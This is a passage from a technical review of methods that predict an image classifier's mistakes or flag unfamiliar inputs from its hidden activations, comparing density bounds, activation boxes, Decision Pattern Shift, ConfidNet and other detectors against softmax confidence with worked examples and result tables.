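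The experiments used ResNet-50 and VGG16, an older convolutional network, with 42,500 pictures for training and 7,500 for validation. The networks had accuracies of 91% to 92% on CIFAR-10 and 70% to 73% on CIFAR-100. The table gives the AUROC for ranking mistakes on ordinary test pictures and for telling unfamiliar pictures from ordinary ones, averaged over five training runs:

| Task | VGG16, entropy | VGG16, density bound | ResNet-50, entropy | ResNet-50, density bound |
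|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on CIFAR-10 | 0.914 | 0.907 | 0.890 | 0.889 |
| Mistakes on CIFAR-100 | 0.856 | 0.864 | 0.859 | 0.827 |
| CIFAR-10 network, CIFAR-100 pictures | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.822 | 0.862 |
| CIFAR-10 network, house numbers | 0.869 | 0.886 | 0.858 | 0.915 |
| CIFAR-100 network, CIFAR-10 pictures | 0.725 | 0.738 | 0.745 | 0.750 |
| CIFAR-100 network, house numbers | 0.786 | 0.797 | 0.814 | 0.807 |

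Networks make more mistakes on inputs with rare activation patterns. Ranking inputs by pattern rarity identified mistakes with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.91, far above chance. But output entropy ranked mistakes better in three of the four comparisons, by 0.001 to 0.032, as we would expect on familiar data from the theory of loss prediction.

The density bound did better on unfamiliar pictures, beating entropy in seven of eight comparisons, with an average gain of about 0.018. Flagging these pictures is useful because few if any belong to a class the network knows, so nearly every prediction on them is wrong. The bound's mistakes in rating some of them as safe were also understandable. When Ji and colleagues showed CIFAR-100 pictures to a CIFAR-10 network, the bound gave lower risk to mammals and vehicles, which resemble the CIFAR-10 classes, than to most other things. A class's risk rank correlated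 with its dissimilarity to the CIFAR-10 classes at 0.51 for the bound and 0.25 for entropy.

Ji and colleagues conclude that the density bound is the better method on average over both kinds of task. In their summary, they report that it is 0.006 behind the best method at ranking mistakes, but that figure matches the CIFAR-10 results alone. Including CIFAR-100 raises the difference to 0.011, compared with 0.003 for entropy. The bound is still better overall because of its results on unfamiliar pictures.

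Their other measure, the average accuracy of accepted predictions, is probably unreliable for the MSP. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, it was 0.984 for entropy, 0.983 for the density bound and only 0.832 for the MSP. But the MSP had the highest AUROC of the three, 0.895, and 0.832 is lower than the network's accuracy with every prediction accepted. The MSP's figure is probably low because they spaced their 1,000 thresholds evenly, which leaves too few near 1 to separate the thousands of confidences there.

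Unlike entropy, the density bound needs no output probabilities, so it can also be used with networks that predict a quantity instead of a class.

### How steep the function is at the input

A pattern also determines how strongly the logits react to small changes in the input. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) measured sensitivity with the input–output Jacobian, a table of the derivatives of each class probability with respect to each pixel. Its norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, can be computed without labels. When faint random noise is added to a picture, the expected squared change in the probabilities is about the squared norm times the variance of the noise.

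Novak and colleagues trained thousands of fully connected networks, nearly all to 100% training accuracy. Networks with a higher average norm on test images had larger dataset-level generalisation gaps. They also plotted the norm against the loss for 1,000 individual test images, using five networks on each of four datasets. The images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones.

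The case of two classes shows why. If the network gives the correct class a probability of p, then

norm = √2 × p(1 − p) × length of g,

where g is the gradient of the difference between the two logits with respect to the pixels. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5. It is 0.0099 both at p = 0.99, where the loss is 0.01, and at p = 0.01, where the loss is 4.6. So for a given g, a confident mistake has exactly the same norm as an equally confident correct prediction.

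This formula also separates the effect of confidence on the norm from the effect of the activation pattern. Within a linear region, the logits are linear in the pixels, so g is the same for every input there. If g also had the same length in every region, the norm would rank inputs exactly as the MSP does, so it can add information only through differences in g. Novak and colleagues found that the Jacobian of the logits, which leaves out the probabilities, predicted test performance less well than the Jacobian of the probabilities, so confidence probably accounts for much of the norm's success.

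They also counted how often the activation pattern changes as an image shifts sideways pixel by pixel. Across networks of different sizes, this count was not generally related to the generalisation gap, because larger networks have more units that can switch.

The size of a region doesn't clearly show how familiar an input is either. In a 20-layer network for MNIST, Novak and colleagues found that patterns change less often near training digits than between them, so regions were larger there. A study by He and colleagues found nearly the opposite in networks with one hidden layer of about 50 units, where regions containing real digits tended to be narrower than regions containing random inputs. In those networks, 1,000 random inputs would occupy fewer than 200 regions. A method that treats inputs in large regions as safe could therefore work on one network and fail on another.

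### Units that training never switched on

A count of differing units gives each one equal weight, but a unit that was off for all the training data is a special case. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) shows this with a six-unit ReLU network that learns the line y = 2x + 1 from inputs between 0 and 1.98. Each unit switches on when x exceeds its threshold.

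In one version, all six thresholds start at 1. Every unit is on for part of the training data, so training adjusts all of them, and the test loss falls steadily. In the other version, one threshold starts at 2, just above the largest training input. That unit is off for every training example, so its weights don't affect the training loss and never change. The unit switches on for test inputs above 2, and its arbitrary starting weights alter the prediction. The test loss stays higher than in the first version.

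A similar case occurs in the density example, where the third unit is off in both 1100 and 1000. If that unit was off throughout training, a test input with the pattern 1110 depends on weights that training never adjusted, even though the pattern's density is high. Smoothing by Hamming distance can't detect this, because it treats a difference in that unit the same as a difference in a unit that often switched during training.

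The experiment is a regression on a line and provides little evidence of how often this happens in image classifiers. But He and colleagues cite earlier work that found many ReLU units in a trained network were either on for all training examples or off for all of them.

### From patterns to boxes

On/off patterns also don't record how strongly a unit responds. The survey *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes two ways to keep some of this information. One is to record several levels for each unit instead of two, but Hamming distances between such records are hard to interpret. The other is to store the range of values each unit takes on the training data.

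*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) groups training pictures within each class that have similar activation patterns. For each group, it stores the lowest and highest value of each measurement, and these limits form a box. The method then counts how many of a new picture's measurements lie outside each box of the predicted class. The lowest count is the picture's risk score.

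In a convolutional network, the same feature can appear anywhere in a picture, so comparing units position by position would make a shifted cat look unfamiliar. The method therefore records, for each channel, the fraction of positions at which it is on and its lowest and highest values. If a channel was on at 10% to 30% of positions for every picture in a group, a new picture in which it is on at 45% of positions adds one to the score for that group's box.

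They tested the method on residual networks, with one set of unfamiliar pictures very different from the training data and another set more similar to it. A variant computes the score for every class and averages these scores using the network's probabilities as weights, so it partly reflects confidence. The AUROC values are for telling familiar from unfamiliar pictures:

| Training data | Unfamiliar pictures | MSP | Boxes, predicted class | Boxes, all classes |
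|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | very different | 0.907 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| CIFAR-100 | very different | 0.778 | 0.880 | 0.887 |
| ImageNet | very different | 0.852 | 0.918 | 0.951 |
| CIFAR-10 | similar | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-100 | similar | 0.803 | 0.775 | 0.800 |
| ImageNet | similar | 0.760 | 0.755 | 0.786 |

On very different pictures, the boxes beat the maximum softmax probability (MSP) by 0.04 to 0.10 even without using the probabilities, and they also beat nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis distances between features. On similar pictures, the boxes for the predicted class beat the MSP only for CIFAR-10.

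The measurement closest to an on/off pattern shows this contrast most clearly. When boxes were built only from the fraction of positions at which each channel is on, the AUROC rose from 0.945 to 0.958 for CIFAR-10 versus very different pictures, but fell from 0.775 to 0.721 for CIFAR-100 versus similar pictures. Boxes built only from the penultimate features reached 0.796 on the CIFAR-100 comparison. Yahiaoui and colleagues did not test whether any of these scores can rank mistakes on familiar pictures.

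## Does a shift in the channels behind a decision track the gap?

The boxes count an unusual response in any channel, even one that hardly affects the prediction. Deng and colleagues instead multiply each channel's response by its effect on one class's logit. The resulting list of numbers is the picture's decision pattern, and the Decision Pattern Shift (DPS) is its difference from the typical pattern in training. In their experiments, DPS correlated strongly with the per-sample generalisation gap. But they computed DPS using each test picture's correct label, so the correlation doesn't show that DPS can predict the gap without labels.

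### From activations to contributions

A channel applies one filter at every position in the picture, which produces a grid of activations. Computing the decision pattern for a class takes three steps:

1. Average each channel's activations over all positions.
2. Average the gradient of the class's logit with respect to those activations, again over all positions. This is the channel's weight for the class.
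3. Multiply the two averages to get the channel's contribution.

The weights come from *Grad-CAM* (2016), which uses them to draw heatmaps of the regions that support a class. A decision pattern instead shows which features provide that support. Deng and colleagues show two dog pictures with very similar decision patterns but quite different heatmaps. In both patterns, a few channels make large contributions and most make almost none.

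Many convolutional networks average each channel over the picture and then apply a single linear layer. In these networks, the contributions add up to the logit, apart from a constant factor and the layer's bias. If more layers follow, the sum only approximates the logit. According to *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020), averaging the gradients can misrepresent which parts of a picture the network used. Suppose a channel has activations of 2 and 0 at two positions, with gradients of 1 and −1. The activation of 2 raises the logit, but the average gradient is 0, so the channel's contribution is 0.

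To find a class's typical pattern, Deng and colleagues scale each training picture's pattern to a length of 1 and average the patterns over the class. The shift of a test picture x is then

DPS(x) = 1 − cosine similarity between x's pattern for its true class and that class's average pattern.

The cosine similarity is 1 when two patterns have the same proportions, whatever their sizes, and it falls as the proportions diverge.

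For example, suppose a network has three channels and two classes. Its linear layer has weights (2, 1, 0) for dog and (0, 1, 2) for cat. Every training dog has average activations of (2, 1, 0), so its channels contribute (4, 1, 0) to the dog logit. Every training cat has average activations of (0, 1, 2), so its channels contribute (0, 1, 4) to the cat logit.

A new picture shows a dog that looks rather like a cat, and its activations are (0.5, 1, 2). Its contributions to the dog logit are (1, 1, 0), which sum to 2, and its contributions to the cat logit are (0, 1, 4), which sum to 5. The network therefore predicts a cat with probability 0.953. The loss is 3.05, compared with 0.02 for the training dogs, so the gap is 3.03. The cosine similarity between (1, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 0) is 5 / (√2 × √17) = 0.86, so the DPS is 0.14.

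### From the pattern to the loss

Deng and colleagues use a Taylor expansion to explain why a changed pattern should go with a larger loss. Let g be the true class's logit for the new picture and m the mean of that logit over the training pictures of the class. Let P be the probability of the true class when its logit is m. If g changes while all other logits stay fixed, the slope of the cross-entropy loss at m is P − 1 and its second derivative is P(1 − P). The loss is therefore approximately

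−ln P + (1 − P) × (m − g) + ½ × P(1 − P) × (m − g)².

Since the contributions add up to the logit, m − g is the total drop in the contributions. Subtracting the mean training loss, which is close to −ln P, leaves

gap ≈ (1 − P) × drop + ½ × P(1 − P) × drop².

Deng and colleagues point out that ½ × P(1 − P) is never more than 0.125. They therefore expect the first term to dominate for modest changes, so the gap should grow roughly linearly with the drop.

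The approximation badly underestimates the gap for the cat-like dog. The drop is 5 − 2 = 3 and P is 0.982, so the two terms are 0.05 and 0.08, and the estimated gap is 0.13 instead of 3.03. Most of the shortfall arises because the approximation holds the other logits fixed, whereas the cat logit is 1 for training dogs and 5 for this picture. If the cat logit had stayed at 1, the gap would have been 0.30.

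The second term is also larger than the first here. The ratio of the second to the first is ½ × P × drop, so in a network that fits its training data well, the first term dominates only if the drop is much smaller than 2.

The last step of the argument replaces the total drop with the cosine, but either can be zero when the other is not. Contributions of (1, 4, 0) to the dog logit add up to 5, the same total as for a training dog, so the drop is 0, but the DPS is 0.53. Contributions of (0.4, 0.1, 0) give a drop of 4.5 and a DPS of 0. Deng and colleagues acknowledge the difference but argue that the two usually rise together in practice. The derivation gives a reason to expect some correlation, but only experiments can show how strong it is.

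### The measured correlations

Deng and colleagues trained VGG, residual and GoogLeNet-type networks on CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and 50 classes of ImageNet. Across individual test images, the Pearson correlation between DPS and the gap was 0.930 for VGG16 on CIFAR-100 and at least 0.78 for every network and dataset, so a straight line explained at least 61% of the variation in the gap.

Nearly all the correlations remained above 0.8 when both quantities were averaged over each class or each test set. The result for whole test sets is based on few points because each pairing of a dataset with a network gives only one.

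They also measured the shift in raw activations, without the class weights. Its overall correlation with the gap was about as high as that of DPS. The two measures differed on the correct predictions, nearly 40% of which had a large shift in activations but a small DPS. We would expect this if some channels respond to things that don't affect the decision, such as the background. Suppose the example network had a fourth channel that was silent in training and had a weight of 0 for both classes. A typical dog on an unusual lawn might have activations of (2, 1, 0, 3). The raw activations would then shift by 0.40, but the logits, the loss and the DPS would stay the same.

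A network trained on wrong labels has less reliable average patterns. When Deng and colleagues randomly changed 20% of the CIFAR-100 training labels, the correlation for VGG16 fell from 0.930 to 0.855. Changing 40% lowered it further.

A single average may also represent a class poorly if the network recognises that class in several ways. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of flamingos photographed from different distances. A normal close-up of a flamingo may be far from the class average.

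### Five kinds of degradation

To see how DPS changes as a network does worse, Deng and colleagues plotted its distribution over test pictures for VGG16 networks in five situations:

| Situation | Test pictures | Accuracy gap or drop | DPS values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good generalisation | CIFAR-10 classes the network handles well | under 3% | mostly near 0 |
| Ordinary weakness | CIFAR-10 classes it handles less well | over 10% | somewhat higher |
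| Corruption | CIFAR-10 with snow, blur or altered contrast | about 25%, 50% and 70% | higher as accuracy falls |
| New source | STL-10, reduced to CIFAR-10's size | under 20% | similar to ordinary weakness |
| Shortcut | digits in colours that no longer match their class | not stated | several separate peaks |

The STL-10 result suggests that DPS responds to how well the network classifies the images, not simply to the change of dataset. The network failed differently on the digits. In training, each digit nearly always appeared in one particular colour, so the network learned to rely on colour. When the colours were random, each colour activated its own set of channels, which produced the separate peaks.

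The continuous path from good generalisation to collapse that Deng and colleagues describe in these distributions is partly a result of how they measure it. They compare each picture with the average for its true class. Under heavy corruption, the network assigns most pictures to other classes, and the evidence for the true class is usually weaker when the network chooses another one. That alone would tend to raise DPS.

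### What the correct label contributes

The cross-entropy loss depends on the label only through the probability of the true class. DPS uses the same label to select one logit, then examines the contributions that add up to it. This gives it information about the loss that no label-free method has. Part of the correlation therefore comes from using the label, although the correlation is not guaranteed, because the cosine ignores the size of the contributions and all the other logits.

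A score that only separates correct predictions from mistakes could produce a correlation as high as those reported. Suppose a network classifies 80% of test pictures correctly, and the loss has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 on those pictures, and a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5 on the rest. A score of 0 for every correct prediction and 1 for every mistake would have a Pearson correlation of 0.86 with the loss. This score would not show which mistakes are worse, and computing it would require already knowing which predictions are wrong.

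Deng and colleagues do not report two controls that would help to separate the effect of the pattern from that of the label. One is to calculate the correlation separately for correct and wrong predictions. The other is to compare DPS with the true class's logit, which uses the label but ignores how the evidence is spread over the channels. If the logit correlated with the gap as strongly as DPS does, the proportions of the pattern would add little.

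The label also affects their evidence that decision patterns are well organised. On residual networks, the average cosine similarity between pictures of the same class was 0.93 to 0.97 for decision patterns, depending on the dataset, and 0.78 to 0.89 for raw activations. The average patterns of different classes were also further apart than the average activations. But the clearer separation is not all due to differences between the pictures, because each class's decision pattern includes that class's weights, which can separate two classes even if their activations are identical. In the example network, activations of (1, 1, 1) give contributions of (2, 1, 0) for dog and (0, 1, 2) for cat, whose cosine similarity is 0.2.

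*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) raises the same problem for methods that explain predictions. It argues that using the true label mixes the network's accuracy into the evaluation, and that users often have only the prediction, so it explains the predicted class by default. In one example, a network mistakes a tiger shark for a hammerhead, and the explanation suggests it did so because the tiger shark's tail resembles a hammerhead.

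When the labels are known, DPS can still help explain why a network failed. For the cat-like dog, it shows that the first channel contributed only 1 to the dog logit instead of the usual 4. Deng and colleagues also suggest using DPS for early warnings of poor generalisation and for unlabelled inputs, though the latter would require a different version.

### Comparing with the predicted class

The obvious label-free version compares a picture's pattern for the predicted class with that class's training average. On the cat-like dog it fails completely. The contributions to the cat logit are (0, 1, 4), exactly the average for training cats, so the shift is 0 although the loss is 3.05. The table shows this picture with three other dogs:

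| Dog picture | Activations | Logits (dog, cat) | MSP | Loss | Shift from true class | Shift from predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | (2, 1, 0) | 5, 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Faint | (0.2, 0.1, 0) | 0.5, 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0 | 0 |
| Next to a cat | (2, 1, 3) | 5, 7 | 0.88 | 2.13 | 0 | 0.003 |
| Cat-like | (0.5, 1, 2) | 2, 5 | 0.95 | 3.05 | 0.14 | 0 |

The shift from the true class picks out only the last picture. It misses the faint dog because the proportions are normal. It also misses the dog next to a cat, because all the evidence for a dog is present and the error comes from the evidence for a cat. The shift from the predicted class misses all three. The MSP is at least somewhat lower for each of them than for the typical dog.

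Weighting the network's two possible answers by their probabilities doesn't help much either. For the cat-like dog, this gives 0.953 × 0 + 0.047 × 0.14 = 0.007. When the network is confidently wrong, the comparison that would reveal the mistake gets almost no weight.

These are constructed cases, and real networks have hundreds of channels, so a misclassified picture will rarely match the wrong class's average exactly. The two versions of DPS are identical for correct predictions, so the finding that DPS stays small on many correct predictions with large activation shifts also applies to the label-free version. It is still unknown whether mistakes have a larger shift from the predicted class than correct predictions do.

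*FAST* (2024) gives some reason to expect a difference. It ranks features by their average contribution to confident correct predictions, in a small network for pictures of clothing and in VGG16 for CIFAR-10. The top features also had a strong effect on confident mistakes, and the bottom features could still matter a great deal in them. Such unusual contributions could reveal an error. But a cosine depends mostly on the largest contributions, so a few unusual small ones will hardly change it if the largest are normal.

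Multiplying by the class weights prevents false alarms about irrelevant features, but it may also remove evidence of a mistake. In raw activations, the cat-like dog has a shift of 0.02 from the average cat, because the first channel is slightly active in this picture and inactive in training cats. The decision pattern multiplies that activation by the cat weight of 0, which removes the only sign that the picture shows a dog.

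### Published tests of related measures

No published study appears to have tested label-free DPS on a classifier's own mistakes. The closest method, by Dreyer and colleagues, calculates how much each channel contributed to the predicted class by passing the logit's value backwards through the network and dividing it among the units. For each class, it fits a mixture of Gaussians to the contributions from that class's training pictures. A new picture gets a high risk score when its contributions are improbable under the predicted class's mixture.

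Dreyer and colleagues tested this on three networks trained to recognise 200 bird species. Their method distinguished birds from rooms, landscapes, textures and other objects with an average AUROC of 0.980, compared with 0.920 for the maximum softmax probability (MSP) and 0.808 for a Mahalanobis distance between raw activations. The energy score did slightly better than their method on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

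They also compared contributions with raw activations, using groups of related animal classes from ImageNet. The task was to identify as outliers any pictures from other classes in the same group. Multiplying activations by gradients, which is close to what DPS does, gave an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.78 on the three networks, compared with 0.56 to 0.61 for average activations.

These results support using contributions instead of raw activations, but they concern unfamiliar pictures. A mistake on a familiar class may be harder to detect, because the evidence for the wrong answer can look normal. This can happen with unfamiliar pictures too. One network classified a blurred photograph as a Windsor tie, and the picture matched the class's training pattern because many training pictures of ties were also blurred.

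*Classifier-head Informed Feature Masking and Prototype-based Logit Smoothing for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) compares raw activations without using labels. It multiplies a picture's logits by the cosine similarity between the picture's penultimate features and a typical feature vector for the predicted class. This works like a separate temperature for each picture, lowering confidence most on pictures that don't resemble their predicted class. With the average cat as the typical vector, the cat-like dog has a similarity of 0.976, so the confidence only drops from 0.953 to 0.949.

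Gogulapati tested a predicted-class comparison on mistakes, using the distance between raw activations instead of the cosine between contributions. He rescaled each penultimate feature by its mean and standard deviation, then averaged the features of correctly classified reference pictures in each class. On CIFAR-10 test pictures, the mean distance from the predicted class's average was 0.714 for mistakes and 0.558 for correct predictions, so mistakes tend to lie further away, unlike the cat-like dog.

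The distance was still worse than confidence at ranking mistakes, with an AUROC of 0.822 against 0.923 for the MSP. Among the 5,000 predictions with the smallest distances, 48 were wrong, compared with 8 among the 5,000 with the highest MSP. Gogulapati suggests that a stronger distance might do better.

One such refinement compares the predicted class with the nearest other class. Trust Score does this by dividing the distance to the nearest other class by the distance to the predicted class, leaving out unusual training examples. In Shin and Kim's experiments, however, it matched or beat the MSP's AUROC in only 17 of 385 comparisons. Label-free DPS would have to do considerably better than Trust Score to be worth computing.

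### Shifts in whole circuits

Some measures of internal change work without test labels, but they apply to whole test sets rather than single inputs. *Inside-Out* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies circuits in vision transformers, meaning the parts of a network and the causal connections between them that produce a behaviour. Its Circuit Shift Score measures how a model's circuit changes on unlabelled data. Across several tasks, the score improved the correlation with performance under distribution shift by an average of 34.1% over existing label-free measures.

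Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, argue that activations alone are not enough, because two networks can reach the same activations through different connections and then behave differently on new data. They extract a circuit for each class in each domain, such as photographs or sketches. Their score is the average similarity between circuits for the same class in different domains, minus the average similarity between circuits for different classes.

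On 48 networks trained to recognise seven classes in four visual styles, the score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on a style left out of training, compared with 0.58 for a standard measure of similarity between activations. The subtraction accounts for confusion between classes, which DPS omits when it is computed for one class alone. But the score ranks networks rather than individual images, and extracting the circuits requires enough data from each domain.

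A convincing test of label-free DPS on single pictures would compute every shift from the predicted class before revealing the test labels. Mistakes would need to have larger shifts than correct predictions with the same MSP, since otherwise MSP would detect errors just as well with less computation. To predict the gap as well as detect errors, the shift would also have to distinguish mistakes with small losses from those with large ones. A line fitted on labelled validation pictures could then convert the shift into units of loss, and the resulting estimates would have to be closer to the measured gaps than recalibrated self-entropy estimates are.

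## Can a second model learn to read errors from the hidden layers?

The slightly active first channel is the only sign that the cat-like dog is not a cat, and label-free DPS discards it. A second model trained on examples of the classifier's mistakes can learn how much weight to give each channel.

### The recipe

1. Run the frozen classifier on labelled pictures that it did not train on, and record its activations at one or more layers.
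2. Mark each prediction as right or wrong, or record its loss.
3. Train a small model to predict the mark or the loss from the activations.
4. Run the classifier and the small model on new pictures without labels.

Subtracting the mean training loss, or the training error rate if the small model predicts mistakes, then gives the estimated gap.

One of the simplest choices for the small model is logistic regression, which adds up the activations with learned weights and turns the sum s into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). For the three-channel network, suppose it learns

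s = 8 × channel 1 + 8 × channel 3 − 20.

A typical dog, with activations of (2, 1, 0), and a typical cat, with (0, 1, 2), both have a sum of −4 and a 2% probability of a mistake. The cat-like dog, with (0.5, 1, 2), has a sum of 0 and a probability of 50%, although the classifier's own confidence implies only 5%. The probability is almost 100% for the dog next to a cat. The second model has learned that the classifier often errs when a picture contains evidence for both animals. But it gives the faint dog a probability near zero, even though the MSP for that picture is only 0.60. Including the classifier's output probabilities among the second model's inputs therefore helps.

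The theorem of Gollakota and colleagues still applies, so a second model can beat the classifier's own loss estimate only if the activations reveal errors in the classifier's probabilities.

### Why training data are poor teaching material

A classifier that gets nearly everything right gives the second model few mistakes to learn from. At 99.9% accuracy, it makes only 50 mistakes on 50,000 training pictures, but the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features. The second model can therefore easily find features that separate those mistakes from the correct predictions by chance. It can also reach 99.9% accuracy by predicting "correct" every time.

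The classifier's weights have also adapted to the training pictures, so its activations may look cleaner on these pictures than on new ones. Held-out pictures avoid this problem, and the classifier usually gets a larger share of them wrong. At 93% accuracy, it misclassifies 350 out of 5,000. However, holding out 5,000 pictures leaves the classifier with that many fewer to learn from.

### Early error predictors

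*Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes* (2018) trains a linear classifier, called a probe, at every layer to predict the correct class from that layer's activations. A second model, the meta-model, takes the outputs of all the probes and predicts whether the network's final answer is right. For example, the meta-model can learn how often the network is wrong when the probes at the middle layers predict dog but the final output is cat.

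Yoo and Kweon (2019), in *Learning Loss for Active Learning*, predicted a classifier's loss on unlabelled pictures to choose which ones were worth paying someone to label. Their loss-prediction module takes activations from four blocks of the classifier, an 18-layer residual network. It averages each channel over the picture, reduces each block's averages to 128 numbers and combines the results into one predicted loss. The module trains together with the classifier, on the same training pictures.

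Yoo and Kweon first trained the module to minimise squared error, which worked badly. The classifier's losses shrink as training goes on, so the module mostly learned to follow their overall level. They then compared pictures in pairs. If picture A has a higher loss than picture B, the module's penalty is

max(0, 1 − (predicted loss of A − predicted loss of B)).

With predicted losses of 0.8 and 0.5, for example, the penalty is 0.7 whether the true losses are 2.0 and 0.3 or 0.02 and 0.003. The module can therefore learn to rank inputs by loss even from the tiny losses of a well-fitted classifier. But its outputs are not in units of loss, so converting them into gaps requires a further fit on labelled data.

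On CIFAR-10 test pictures, the module eventually put 90.7% of pairs in the right order. Yoo and Kweon do not give the same figure for entropy. Choosing pictures by predicted loss led to a classifier with 91.0% accuracy, against 90.6% for entropy, a small advantage. The advantage was larger for locating body joints in photographs, where the network has no class probabilities. Predicted loss had a correlation of 0.68 with true loss on that task, against 0.45 for an entropy computed from the network's heatmaps.

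*Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) introduced ConfidNet, which predicts the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. ConfidNet passes features from the classifier's penultimate layer through five further layers, which are trained to minimise squared error while the classifier stays frozen. A second stage of training also adjusts a copy of the classifier's earlier layers, leaving the original classifier and its predictions unchanged.

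The true-class probability equals e^(−loss), so minus the logarithm of ConfidNet's output gives an estimate of the cross-entropy loss, which tends to be too low. Suppose that among pictures with the same features, half have a true-class probability of 0.98 and half have 0.02. The best output under squared error is the average, 0.50, which corresponds to a loss of 0.69, but the average loss of these pictures is 1.97.

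Corbière and colleagues compared ConfidNet with the MSP by AUROC and by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of flagged predictions that are wrong, and recall is the share of all mistakes that are flagged. The AUPR averages precision over all levels of recall, and a random ranking scores about the error rate. They also trained ConfidNet on 10% of the data, held out from the classifier, instead of on the classifier's training set:

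| Task | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, ConfidNet | AUPR, MSP | AUPR, ConfidNet on training data | AUPR, ConfidNet on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.971 | 0.978 | 0.377 | 0.573 | 0.334 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.351 | 0.439 | 0.342 |
| House numbers | 0.932 | 0.934 | 0.482 | 0.507 | 0.480 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.915 | 0.921 | 0.454 | 0.499 | 0.489 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.863 | 0.720 | 0.737 | 0.739 |
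| Road scenes, by pixel | 0.844 | 0.850 | 0.485 | 0.503 | 0.502 |

ConfidNet beat the MSP on every task, but by at most 0.007 in AUROC. In the later FD-Shifts benchmark, it did not consistently beat the MSP.

Surprisingly, held-out data were better only on CIFAR-100, and only slightly. The likely reason is that the training and held-out sets contain similar numbers of mistakes. If a digit classifier gets 99.8% of 54,000 training pictures and 98% of 6,000 held-out pictures right, it makes 108 mistakes on the first set and 120 on the second, so holding data out provides only 12 more mistakes to learn from. On CIFAR-100, the classifier was 95.6% accurate on training pictures and 66.0% accurate on held-out ones, so it made roughly 2,000 and 1,700 mistakes.

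ConfidNet also depends less on mistakes because its target is the true-class probability. For a correctly classified training image, a target of 0.7 gives more information than the label "right". When Corbière and colleagues used right and wrong as targets instead, the AUPR on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.499 to 0.480. Held-out data are therefore most useful when the set is large enough to contain many mistakes, or when the target records only right and wrong.

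In *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*, Gorbett and Blanchard (2020) trained a linear support vector machine, which separates two groups with a flat boundary. Its inputs were the penultimate features and the output probabilities, sorted from highest to lowest. On ordinary mistakes, it had an AUROC of 0.939 on CIFAR-10, against 0.930 for the MSP, but the classifier made only 475 mistakes there, so the difference could easily be chance. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes, it did worse than the MSP, with 0.847 against 0.860.

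The detector's advantage was much larger on other kinds of error. Gorbett and Blanchard added corrupted pictures, pictures of unknown classes and adversarial examples, which are pictures deliberately altered to fool the network. On these and ordinary mistakes combined, the detector's AUROC for CIFAR-10 was 0.969, against 0.925 for the MSP. But the detector had to be trained on each kind of error. When Gorbett and Blanchard left ordinary mistakes out of its training data, its AUROC on them was 0.863, well below the MSP's 0.930.

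### Spectral drift

Arunan proposed in July 2026 that a classifier's mistakes show up in how its activations change from layer to layer. The method treats each channel's activations as a signal and uses a Fourier transform to measure how strongly the signal varies at different frequencies. Spectral drift is the distance between these measurements at consecutive layers. The error detector combines the frequency measurements with wavelets, which describe variation at several scales, and with simple statistics such as the mean and variance. It computes these features at five points in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and passes them in order through a small recurrent network.

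The average drift was 6.99 for mistakes and 6.86 for correct predictions, a difference of 1.9%. The standard deviation within each group was about 1, so the two groups overlap almost completely. If drift is normally distributed in both groups, drift alone has an AUROC of about 0.54. The difference is statistically significant because there were 10,000 pictures, but it is far too small to identify individual mistakes.

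The full detector scored AUROCs of 0.500, 0.909 and 0.962 in three runs, for a mean of 0.790 and a standard deviation of 0.253. Drift doesn't seem to explain the two good runs. When Arunan removed the frequency measurements from the detector that had scored 0.909, its AUROC rose to 0.958. Removing the wavelets lowered it to 0.871, and removing the simple statistics, to 0.883. These changes are hard to interpret because they are much smaller than the spread across runs.

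The reported advantage over confidence is not credible either, because it depends on a suspiciously low AUROC of 0.505 for the MSP. Ji and colleagues measured 0.895 with the same architecture and dataset, and the detector's average is about 0.10 lower than that. Arunan's other baselines are just as odd. Averaging three networks normally ranks mistakes well, but here it scored 0.502.

Arunan took the ordinary mistakes for both training and testing the detector from the CIFAR-10 validation set, and does not describe a split between them. If the training and test mistakes overlap, the two high scores may partly reflect memorised pictures. In a preliminary test on a smaller network, ResNet-18, the detector scored 0.519.

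### Sparse features for CLIP

CLIP matches pictures with text, and can classify a picture without further training by choosing the class name that fits it best. CLIP was not fitted to the labels of datasets such as ImageNet, so even their training pictures can provide many examples of its mistakes.

*FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, September 2026) trained an error predictor on such mistakes. The method first converts CLIP's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites them as a much longer list of 49,152 entries, most of which are zero. Each entry ideally stands for one recognisable concept, such as a guitar or a butterfly. The method averages the entries over the parts of the picture, keeps the 300 largest and passes them to a five-layer network, which predicts whether CLIP is right and, if not, whether the cause is an ordinary mistake, a corrupted picture or an attack. The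 last stage trains the autoencoder and the error predictor together.

The table gives the AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions when the test set includes all three kinds of error:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error predictor on raw activations | 0.776 | 0.682 | 0.646 |
| Sparse features, without the last training stage | 0.821 | 0.734 | 0.702 |
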